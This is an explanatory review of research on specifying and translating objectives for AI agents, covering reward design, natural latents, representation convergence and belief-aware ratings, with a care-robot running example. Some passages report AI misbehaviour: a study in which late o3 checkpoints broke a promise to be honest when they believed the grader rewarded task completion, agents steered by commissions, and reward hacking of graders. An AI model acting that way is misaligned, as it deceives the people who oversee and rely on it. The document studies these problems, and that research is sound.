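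Some contracts leave a term open on purpose, so that a court can decide later with better information. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, fills gaps with general duties such as loyalty. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that designers should train AI agents to observe such duties. One of their examples is a user who asks for a two-week holiday with beach time and "some cool experiences". A sensible user would not define "cool" in advance, but a duty of loyalty would at least rule out choosing a hotel because it paid the agent a commission.

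The comparison with contracts has limits. Courts can hear both sides and consider what happened, while a reward program usually applies its rule within moments, millions of times over. The person carrying boxes also shares a culture with her employer. An AI agent's ability to use the same background knowledge depends on what it has learned and whether its objective gives that knowledge any weight.

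### Publishing the rule and letting people challenge it

A criterion can be useful even if people dispute it. Some traditions in social science require everyone to agree on a concept before anyone measures it, but Jacobs and Wallach think it more practical for researchers to say which understanding of the concept they are measuring. People who understand it differently can then see what the score leaves out, and reject the score for their own purposes without having to claim that it is wrong for everyone.

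The disputes over coding tests and puzzle games support this reply. Engineers could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench because they could read the tests. METR published its estimates under all three rules, so a reader who dislikes its usual treatment of cheating can use another. OpenAI was also able to challenge ARC Prize's scoring. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was. In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compress its history. When ARC Prize tested Astra, it reported scores for both kinds of harness, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference.

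Publishing a benchmark's tasks, however, can let models learn the answers, as happened with SWE-bench. Developers can instead keep the tasks secret and publish only the scoring rule, but then outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair. The people who challenge a rule also sometimes have a stake in the result. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a harness that tripled its score, although that doesn't make its argument wrong. It also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information.

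Publishing a rule helps most when the people it affects can understand it and see the events it is applied to. The care robot's designer could print the formula for the comfort score on the box. The resident could object that the formula ignores her hip, but her daughter would see nothing wrong with it giving a quiet afternoon the highest score.

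## When a concept can be translated from one model to another

To use the care robot's information about pain, the daughter needs a translation from the robot's variables to her own. De Blanc's method looks for the best available translation, which may still be poor. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when someone can be sure that a translation exists, whatever variables the other model uses.

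Two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal workings, a point popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. This makes translating concepts between models look difficult. Yet babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, too few to single out one meaning from every possible one, so they must already have a short list of candidate meanings. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a sign that people form largely the same concepts, and they look for conditions that would guarantee it.

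### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners who both observe X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probability to every combination of values, but may explain the observations with different latent variables. For example, X₁ and X₂ might be the exact states (the position and velocity of every molecule) of two separate chunks of gas in a closed container.

A latent variable Λ *mediates* between the observables if they are independent once its value is known:

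P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

In a gas at equilibrium, temperature accounts for almost everything that one chunk can reveal about another. If Alice doesn't know the temperature, she can learn something about one chunk from the other, because fast molecules in one suggest fast molecules in the other. Once she knows the temperature, she learns almost nothing more about the second chunk by examining the first.

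A latent variable is *redundant* if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Temperature is nearly redundant across two chunks of material, since each chunk contains enough molecules to estimate it precisely.

A natural latent both mediates between the chunks and is redundant, meaning that it can be recovered from either chunk. The temperature together with the exact state of the first chunk would mediate, but nobody could recover that exact state from the second chunk. "Warmer than 20 degrees" is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the chunks also share information about how much warmer.

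### The two theorems

Theorem 1 states that if Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. Roughly, the mediator has to contain anything that both observables reveal.

In the exact case with two observables, fix a value of Λ and let p be the probability, given that value, that Λ′ equals some particular v. Since Λ′ can be read from either observable, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) each equal v with probability p. Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given Λ, so both functions equal v with probability p². But the functions always agree, so this probability is also p. So p = p², and p must be 0 or 1. This holds for every v, so Λ′ has only one possible value once Λ is known.

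Suppose that Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates. Alice's latent is then redundant, so by Theorem 1 Bob's latent determines it. Alice doesn't need to know anything about Bob's model except that his latent mediates. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, and they differ only in how they represent the same information, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Theorem 2 adds the converse. When both latents mediate and Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observables, Alice is *guaranteed* that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

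The "only if" part holds because Bob may use any mediator as his latent, including X₁ itself. X₁ is a mediator because, once its value is known, nothing about it remains uncertain, so it is independent of X₂. If Bob uses X₁, Alice's latent is a function of his only if X₁ determines it. He could also use X₂. Alice's guarantee must cover both choices, so each observable must determine her latent, which is the definition of redundancy.

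Many pairs of observables have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. Real examples, such as temperature, are usually approximate.

### Two batches of 1,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell handle approximation by measuring errors in bits of entropy. The entropy of one variable given another is the average uncertainty about the first that remains after learning the second. It is 0 if the second determines the first, and 1 bit if the first is a fair coin toss independent of the second.

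In their example, Carol has a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because they are independent once the bias is known. The first batch's median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch's median is sometimes different.

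On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips show the bias to within about 0.03, so the first median is seriously in doubt only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53, which make up 6% of the possibilities.

In the approximate version of Theorem 1, the uncertainty about the redundant latent, given the mediator, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A normal approximation gives an actual uncertainty about the median, given the bias, of about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but informative. The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell advise treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 instead of 1,000 separate observables.

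### What the theorems give the evaluator

If the daughter's concept is natural, the theorem guarantees that she can in principle compute it from the robot's variables, however strange those are. This is the direction of translation an evaluator needs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that she can express the robot's concepts in her own terms. Whether her mother has arthritis might be close to a natural concept, because it affects both how her mother walks on Monday and how she gets out of a chair on Thursday, and it explains much of what the two have in common.

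Pain on a single afternoon may produce only one observable sign. Suppose that sign is sighing, and that pain is independent of the temperature. A bedroom sensor records sighs and the temperature, while a kitchen sensor records only the temperature, which is the same throughout the flat. The daughter's model contains both temperature and pain. A robot whose only latent is temperature can explain everything the two sensors have in common and treat sighs as random noise that occurs with the right frequency. It then makes the same predictions as she does for both sensors, but no function of its latent indicates whether her mother is in pain.

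A robot could still have a variable for pain, for instance because one sigh helps it predict the next, so translation would be possible but not guaranteed. A designer could apply the theorem by adding instruments until at least two separate records reveal the concept to be translated. This won't help with facts that leave hardly any trace, which include some of Wentworth's examples in the pointers problem.

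The theorem also requires the two parties to divide the world into the same observables and assign the same probabilities to them, though they may disagree about everything else. Their probabilities will differ if the agent predicts the observables better. If Alice instead took the positions of the molecules in an ideal gas as one observable and their velocities as the other, temperature would no longer be redundant, because it can't be inferred from the positions alone.

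Because the errors are averages, they can also be small when a disaster is possible but rare. Suppose the vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge* had a set of scales as well as its camera. The owner often takes the diamond out, and both instruments show that it has gone. But on one in every thousand days when both show a diamond, the object in the vault is a thief's fake. Someone who sees only the camera has at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, roughly a fifth of the figure for the coins. "The diamond is in the vault" therefore counts as a natural latent with a small error, even though both instruments are wrong whenever the thief succeeds. The vault's system picks plans by their predicted video, so it could make such days much more common.

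Even when a function is guaranteed to exist, someone has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Whether trained models share a geometry

Wentworth and Lorell think natural latents may be common in practice. A natural latent contains the least information that still mediates between the observables, so a system with limited capacity benefits from representing it when predicting one observable from another. They cite evidence that neural networks converge on similar representations.

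The best-known statement of this idea is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). A neural network represents each input as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as a point in a space. Huh and colleagues argued that as vision and language models grow, the distances between these points become more similar from one model to another, and that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

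Their main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they compared the ten nearest images according to a vision model with the ten nearest captions according to a language model. The score was the fraction of items the two lists shared, averaged over all images. Unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Better language models had higher scores.

Some similarity measures rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Longer embeddings produce more similarity by chance, and models with more layers offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for both, they shuffled the captions many times, found the threshold t that shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time, and rescaled each score s to (s − t)/(1 − t), or to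 0 if s was below t.

Gröger and colleagues then measured how strongly the scores correlated with the language model's capability. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment, a global measure that compares all the pairwise similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall geometry, and they describe this as refining the original hypothesis.

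You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while the global measures use numerical similarities. They therefore built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all 1,024 points into a single network with the smallest total length, then counts the links the two networks share. After the same correction, this overlap also generally rose with capability, and all 204 pairs of models scored significantly above chance.

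Agreement on distances was much weaker. One test by You and colleagues gave a shared link about 37% of its full weight if the models' rescaled distances differed by 1%, and scores fell to less than 6% of their former level. Some fall was inevitable under such a strict standard. More importantly, stricter standards also weakened the trend for larger models to agree more.

Whether models converge globally is still an open question. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that Huh and colleagues claimed the strongest kind of agreement based on one of the weakest. But they also show that Gröger's correction can remove a global trend because of how it treats the best match across layers, so global convergence may still be real.

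### Coarse and fine distinctions

A larger collection of images makes neighbour overlap a stricter test. Among 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car. If the collection has millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make for a language model.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test on this scale. With ten neighbours, a pair made up of one vision model and one language model scored 0.135 on the original set and 0.008 on a set of 15 million. Pairs that used the same kind of data, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the size of the set, the scores for vision-language pairs stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories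 but organise the details within them differently.

Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but on another set of images the gains had stopped by 100 to 250 words. At that length, the agreement was 51–58% of that between different vision models, by a measure that compares the full ordering of distances.

The original trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, extending the old trend line predicted the recent models' scores less accurately than using those models' average score for each one. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary language prediction, the trend partly continued.

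An evaluator often needs the kind of detail on which these models disagree. The broad category "an elderly woman lying in bed" includes both a woman who is napping and a woman who is silently in pain.

However, neighbour overlap is only indirect evidence of whether a concept can be translated. Suppose two models both record the colour and pose of every car, but one gives colour ten times as much weight. Their nearest neighbours will often differ, although anyone could read both properties from either model. Two models could also agree on most neighbours even if one lacked the variable the evaluator cares about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more broadly that similarity scores may reflect accidental correlations, and recommends studying what a representation does in the working system. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for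 convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

A more direct test is to build a translator. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for models that turn texts into embeddings. They gave their program a million embeddings from each of two models. The two sets came from different texts, so the program never saw the same text in both forms. It learned to produce translations that another network could not tell from real embeddings. It also had to recover the original embedding when it translated back, and to preserve the similarities between texts.

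Jha and colleagues tested a translation by checking whether the closest to it of many real embeddings came from the same text. The table gives results for models built on different underlying networks, whose embeddings are incompatible without translation.

| Test | Embeddings to choose from | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Texts like those in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
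| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first row is impressive because it suggests that text models share enough structure for a program to match their embeddings without any examples of equivalent ones. But the method is fragile. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from about 92% to 1% when they trained on 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million.

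Another of their tests is closer to what an evaluator wants, because the goal is to identify a concept rather than a matching text. From the translated embedding of each medical record, they guessed ten disease descriptions out of 2,673. For models built on different networks, at least one guess was right for 9–36% of the records, compared with 76–100% when they used the models' own embeddings. Translation usually did better than using one model's embeddings directly in another's space. But the translations lost much of the medical information in the originals, so a daughter who wanted to know about her mother's hip could not rely on them.

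### The effect of reinforcement learning

These studies mostly compare models that learned to predict text or to represent texts and images. Many agents also undergo extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards results regardless of how the agent represents the world and could conceivably move its variables away from concepts that people can read. Koepke and colleagues offer a little indirect evidence on this, since recent models no longer followed the old trend whether or not developers had trained them further after the initial text prediction. But they tested agreement with vision models, not with people.

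Reinforcement learning can change which concepts an agent acts on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained each copy further on invented documents about what its grader rewards, then gave it a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing tasks, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

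The late copy's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. But people easily understand the concept of "what the grader wants", and the model's written reasoning often mentioned it openly. The experiment therefore shows a change in what the model pursues, and doesn't measure whether its concepts became harder to translate.

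## Teaching the agent missing concepts and asking what the user meant

Translation cannot help if the agent's model lacks a concept, or if the user left something out of the instructions. The agent then has to get the missing information from people, either by asking them or by making better use of what they have already written, done or rated. But first, a person or the agent has to notice that something is missing.

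### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as possibly incomplete evidence of what she wants. In the paper's main example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She designs the reward for training maps of grass and dirt. She doesn't anticipate that the robot might meet lava, so she includes no penalty for it.

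The method assumes that the better a reward function makes the robot behave on the training maps, by Alice's true standards, the more likely she is to choose it. Suppose her true wishes give weights w to features such as the number of grass cells crossed. Let φ be the average values of these features when the robot optimises her stated reward on the training maps. The probability that she states that reward is then proportional to

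exp(β w·φ),

where w·φ is the true return and a higher β means a more reliable designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work out which weights are probable. Since the training maps contain no lava, the number of lava cells in φ is 0 whatever she writes. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about the weight of lava, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as it was before.

Suppose that reaching the target earns 20 points, each dirt cell costs 1, and Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0. On a new map, a short route crosses four dirt cells and two lava cells, while a detour crosses ten dirt cells. The robot considers three weights for lava equally likely:

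| True weight of lava | Return of short route | Return of detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 10 |
| 0 | 16 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 | 10 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally scores the short route at 16 and the detour at 10, so it crosses the lava. Uncertainty alone doesn't change its choice, because the short route's average over the three rows is also 16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

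In simulations, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings on the training maps but different readings for lava, with one indicating grass and the other the target. In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw numbers for each cell. It still avoided lava if the reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did much worse if a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could label lava as the target. No human designers took part in these tests.

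Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. If the new map had a pot of gold instead of lava, the robot would avoid it too. Alice couldn't prevent this by adding a bonus for gold, because the robot learns from her reward only through the behaviour that reward produces on the training maps, which contain no gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to use their uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

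Others have tried to get more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, and combines these rewards as evidence about one true reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes work by He and Dragan in which the learner looks for an environment where the stated reward fails, so that a person can see the failure and revise the reward.

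Under inverse reward design, the care robot can detect an unfamiliar situation only if its sensors register a difference. An unusual sigh might make it cautious. But if the resident's silent pain produces the same readings as her naps, which the robot has observed many times, it has no reason to be cautious.

### Demonstrating a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) uses a person's corrections to detect that a robot's reward function lacks a feature. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee, and its reward function covers only the tilt of the cup and its height above the table. The arm moves the cup over a laptop, and someone pushes the arm aside.

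The robot estimates how well its known features explain the push. It assumes that the probability of a corrected path τ is proportional to exp(βR(τ)), where R(τ) is the path's return under the known features, and it estimates β from the push. If the push clearly increases that return, the estimate is high. A push that improves neither tilt nor height looks almost random, so the estimate is low. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks for *feature traces*.

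To give a trace, the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above the laptop to a safe distance. Each position should score higher than all later ones. A trace with 39 positions, the average length in one experiment, therefore gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. A neural network learns from these comparisons to give any position a score between 0 and 1.

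The robot then adds the new feature to its reward function with a weight of 0 and uses the original push to adjust the weight. Suppose the push reduced the path's total score for closeness to the laptop from 8 to 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty for closeness rises from 0 to 0.1 × (8 − 3) = 0.5.

An expert taught a real robot arm six features this way, and it learned most of them accurately. With similar amounts of data, the method also recovered the intended reward more accurately than a standard method that learns from demonstrations of the whole task. However, training on positions and orientations together worked badly because of accidental correlations, so the researchers used only one kind of input for each feature and had to know in advance which kind mattered.

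Bobu and colleagues also ran a user study with 12 people, all with technical backgrounds, who used a simulator because of COVID. Each participant gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, from the laptop and from a person. The resulting features had much smaller errors than an untrained network (p < 0.0001), and their errors were not significantly different from those of an expert's features (p = 0.096). A study this small could easily miss a real difference, and Bobu and colleagues expect non-experts to do somewhat worse. Rewards that used the participants' features were still more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

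The researchers told the participants which features to teach, so the study tested whether people can teach a feature but not whether they can identify a missing one. In a later version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person can teach each feature separately before showing the robot how to combine them. The person then has to think of the features in advance, without a correction to prompt them.

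The original method depends on the person noticing the bad behaviour and the robot detecting that its features can't explain the correction, and either step can fail. If the push also lowers the cup, the robot may infer that the person cares about height and never ask about laptops. The daughter who cannot see that her mother is in pain has no reason to correct the care robot. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to teach a feature as abstract as comfort. Even a nurse could hardly lead the resident through a series of states from severe pain to none so that the robot could record them.

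In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) define the goal of such teaching more generally. They score a robot's representation by how accurately a linear function can recover the person's representation from it, then subtract a penalty for each variable the robot uses. If a person cares only about tilt and distance from the laptop, the best-scoring robot represents exactly those two variables. One that represents only tilt loses points for inaccuracy. A camera image may contain all the information, but it is penalized for its thousands of variables, which also give the robot more chances to learn accidental correlations. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues conclude that better-structured representations improve performance but always require more human effort.

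### Misreading people who overlook something

The person may also be the one who lacks a concept. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bike lane without knowing what a bike lane is. An observer who assumes that she does know might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

Their main example involves a woman, also called Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. On some days, she can reach the bakery only by walking through an unlocked building, but she thinks all the buildings are locked. She goes to the restaurant instead. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, normally assumes that people understand their surroundings correctly, so it can conclude that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues instead infer her reward R and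 her simplified picture of the world T̃ together. By Bayes' rule,

P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

Suppose an observer sees Alice make three trips. On the first, the bakery is on an open street, and she goes there. On the other two, it is behind the buildings, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks both are accessible, and that the observer initially considers her equally likely to prefer either one.

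An observer who assumes that she knows about the unlocked buildings calculates a likelihood of 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0024 for the bakery and 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0451 for the restaurant, so the probability that she prefers the bakery is only 5%. Another observer gives her a 50% chance of not knowing. If she doesn't know, she has no choice on the last two trips, and the likelihoods are 0.95 for the bakery and 0.05 for the restaurant. Averaging the likelihoods over both possibilities gives 0.476 and 0.048, so the probability that she prefers the bakery is 91%.

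Rane and colleagues tested this on small mazes with two goals and passable squares that a walker might take for walls. As in the calculation, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference for a walker who overlooked the passages and reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, while the joint method inferred the right one. They then showed the same paths to 100 people, and 70% correctly identified that walker's preference. In the three easier scenarios, 98% or 99% did.

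People's answers correlated more strongly with the joint method (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), but each correlation rests on only four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that walkers might not pay attention to the passages. The experiment therefore shows that people can allow for a particular oversight when somebody points it out, but not how often they would think of it themselves. The researchers likewise gave the joint method only two ways of seeing the maze to consider.

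In a later position paper, *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can try to align values. The maze example supports a weaker claim, because the joint method inferred the walker's values and concepts at the same time and needed assumptions about how preferences affect behaviour to infer either.

### Two switches and the outcome the user expected

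Someone with mistaken beliefs about the world may also write a reward function that produces the wrong outcome. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, assume that users start with an expected outcome, such as reaching one state and avoiding another, and then choose a reward that would produce it if the agent worked as they believe. The agent should try to infer the expected outcome instead of maximising the reward.

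Their small example has two switches. One takes the agent to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and a supervisor has confused them:

| | Left switch | Right switch |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor believes | Safe | Unsafe |
| What actually happens | Unsafe | Safe |

If the user gives more reward for pressing the left switch, the agent ends up in the unsafe state. If she gave more for the right switch, the agent would reach the safe state, but she would reject that reward because she believes the right switch leads to the unsafe state. With equal rewards, the agent might press either. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no reward function that the user would accept and that also works in reality. They argue that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which look for a single true reward.

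The example supports this only if rewards depend on which switch the agent presses. Giving the agent a point for reaching the safe state would produce the right outcome whichever switch led there, and the supervisor would accept that reward. In the paper's experiments, rewards depend on states. Users could still write an inadequate state-based reward, because they may not mention states they believe the agent can't reach. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot jumping onto a table.

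Their algorithm needs the stated reward, the user's model and an accurate model. It first finds all the plans that would be optimal if the user's model were correct. A state she wants the agent to reach must occur in every plan, and a state she wants it to avoid can't occur in any of them. This gives a list of possible goals and a list of possibly forbidden states. Both lists may be too long, since a plan can pass through a state that the user doesn't care about.

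The agent then looks for a plan that, according to the accurate model, reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. In the switch example, the supervisor expects the agent to press the left switch and reach the safe state, so the safe state is a possible goal and the unsafe one is possibly forbidden. Pressing the right switch reaches the safe state and avoids the unsafe one, so the agent can press it without asking the supervisor.

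If no such plan exists, the agent asks about the states that prevent one. Suppose a door is locked but the user believes it is open, and the only other route crosses a rug. The robot might ask whether it has to go through the doorway and whether it has to avoid the rug. The agent keeps asking until it finds an acceptable plan or establishes that none exists.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of simulated grid. They compared it with a simplified form of inverse reward design that rewarded possible goals, penalised possibly forbidden states and could not ask questions. The averages for the largest grids were:

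| Task | Grid | Questions asked | Seconds taken | Expectations violated by the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

An older querying method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The new algorithm asked far fewer questions than there were squares, and Mechergui and Sreedharan say it is guaranteed never to choose a plan that violates the user's expectations. (As printed, the condition for reaching a goal requires only a visiting frequency of at least zero, which every plan meets. The guarantee needs a positive minimum.) But the program took the answers from the true lists of goals and forbidden states, so the experiments did not test whether people would understand the questions.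 The comparison also provides little evidence about the original form of inverse reward design, because the simplified version left out the probabilities over rewards.

Here the agent detects the problem by comparing the user's model with an accurate one. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the agent already has both models, and that each state in the agent's model corresponds to a state in the user's. The method can therefore correct the user's mistaken beliefs about what actions do, but it cannot give the agent a concept it lacks.

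People can say they want to avoid an outcome even if they couldn't recognise it, so asking what they want can reveal preferences that asking them to judge what happened would miss. For example, the daughter can say that the robot must not leave her mother in silent pain, even though she couldn't recognise an afternoon when this happened. But the robot could only ask her about silent pain if its model had a state for it.

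### Interpreting ratings through the evaluator's beliefs

Designers can take a similar approach with ratings. In a 2017 experiment, people watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand that was only in front of a ball, because it looked as if it had grasped the ball. If the designers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have treated the reward as a reward for grasping. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out when knowing evaluators' beliefs is enough to recover the intended objective. Lang's earlier work on partial observation modelled beliefs as probabilities over everything that might have happened. The newer paper models them using a short list of features, which is closer to how people think.

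Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the values that the evaluator places on the features. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the strengths with which the features are actually present, and b₁, b₂ and so on for the strengths she believes are present. Then

true return = x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + …

her rating = b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …

The designers know the x's, the b's and her ratings, and have to work out the true return of any behaviour. They can do this if every value of r that fits her ratings gives the same true returns. It is enough that the list of x's for every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of the lists of b's for the cases she rated, where weights may be negative. If the designers know nothing else about r, this condition is also necessary.

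The evaluator's beliefs don't have to be correct. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, she rates computer programs and misses a security vulnerability. If she never believes that any program has a vulnerability, her ratings don't show how bad she thinks vulnerabilities are. The ratings are compatible even with a reward function that encourages vulnerabilities. Having her also rate a program whose vulnerability she does notice solves the problem.

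Suppose, for example, that she gives these ratings:

| Program | What is true | What she believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid, with a vulnerability | Valid | 5 |
| B | Valid, with a vulnerability | Valid, with a vulnerability | −5 |

Her rating of A shows that validity is worth 5 to her, and her rating of B then shows that a vulnerability is worth −10. The true return of A is therefore 5 − 10 = −5, although she rated it 5. Inferring her values like this is one way to correct the predictable mistakes that, according to Friedl and colleagues, would otherwise reward an agent for dishonesty.

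The daughter's ratings could help the care robot in the same way. When her mother complains, the daughter believes she is in pain and gives the day a low rating, which shows how much the daughter minds her mother's pain. The robot could apply that value to an afternoon when the mother is in pain but silent, which the daughter would rate highly. But the designers would have to know that the mother was in pain and that the daughter believed she wasn't. The method requires a model, or someone other than the evaluator, to detect what the evaluator missed.

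Designers are unlikely to know anyone's exact list of features. Lang and Forré show that designers can use a richer set instead, provided that each of the person's features is a weighted sum of features in the set and the same weights also convert the believed strengths correctly. With a richer set, more reward functions may fit the same ratings, so designers may need more ratings to rule out the wrong ones. Lang and Forré suggest building the set from the internal variables of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. Their paper is theoretical, and they do not test this suggestion.

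If no combination of the substitute features distinguishes silent pain from a nap, a model that treats the two as identical will fit the daughter's ratings perfectly, so the ratings will not reveal the missing distinction.

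## Writing objectives in ordinary language

Most methods described so far turn the user's words into numbers before a machine can use them, but a language model can work with the words themselves. If the daughter types "keep my mother comfortable", a model will offer sensible suggestions because it has learned from text how people use the word "comfortable". Designers have used this ability in training by having a language model write the reward function as code, judge outputs by general principles, or check each output against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

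### Reward functions written by a language model

*Eureka* (2023) introduced a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4 writes reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and writes a batch of candidates. The system trains an agent on each candidate and keeps the one whose agent performs best. It then gives GPT-4 a summary of the training statistics, asks for improved versions, and repeats the cycle.

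These rewards matched or beat ones written by human experts on 24 of 29 tasks (83%). Later surveys such as *Weights or Skills?* (2026) say that Eureka exceeded the experts on 83% of tasks, which seems to count ties as wins. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards but trained better robots. This fits Singh, Lewis and Barto's argument that the best reward for training an agent can differ from the evaluator's measure.

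But Eureka needs a measure of good performance to choose between candidate rewards. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls Eureka's inability to define this measure for itself a serious limitation. For a simulated robot, a programmer can often write a success condition, such as whether an object has reached its target. For the care robot, GPT-4 could write a dozen plausible comfort rewards from the thermometer, microphone and motion detector, but Eureka would have no way to pick the best.

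Similar systems differ from Eureka mostly in the feedback that the language model receives. Eureka supplies only reward statistics, while *RDA* (2026) has a model look at the robot's behaviour. According to *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), Text2Reward lets people suggest corrections, and CARD has the language model itself judge whether the behaviour matches the goal. CARD reduces the need for a human judge but makes the model's judgment part of the objective.

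### Written principles

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) traces the use of written criteria as rewards to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. The method applies one fixed list of principles to every task. A model writes an answer, criticises it using a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then judges which answer in each pair of new answers better follows the principles, and these judgements replace some of the human comparisons used in RLHF.

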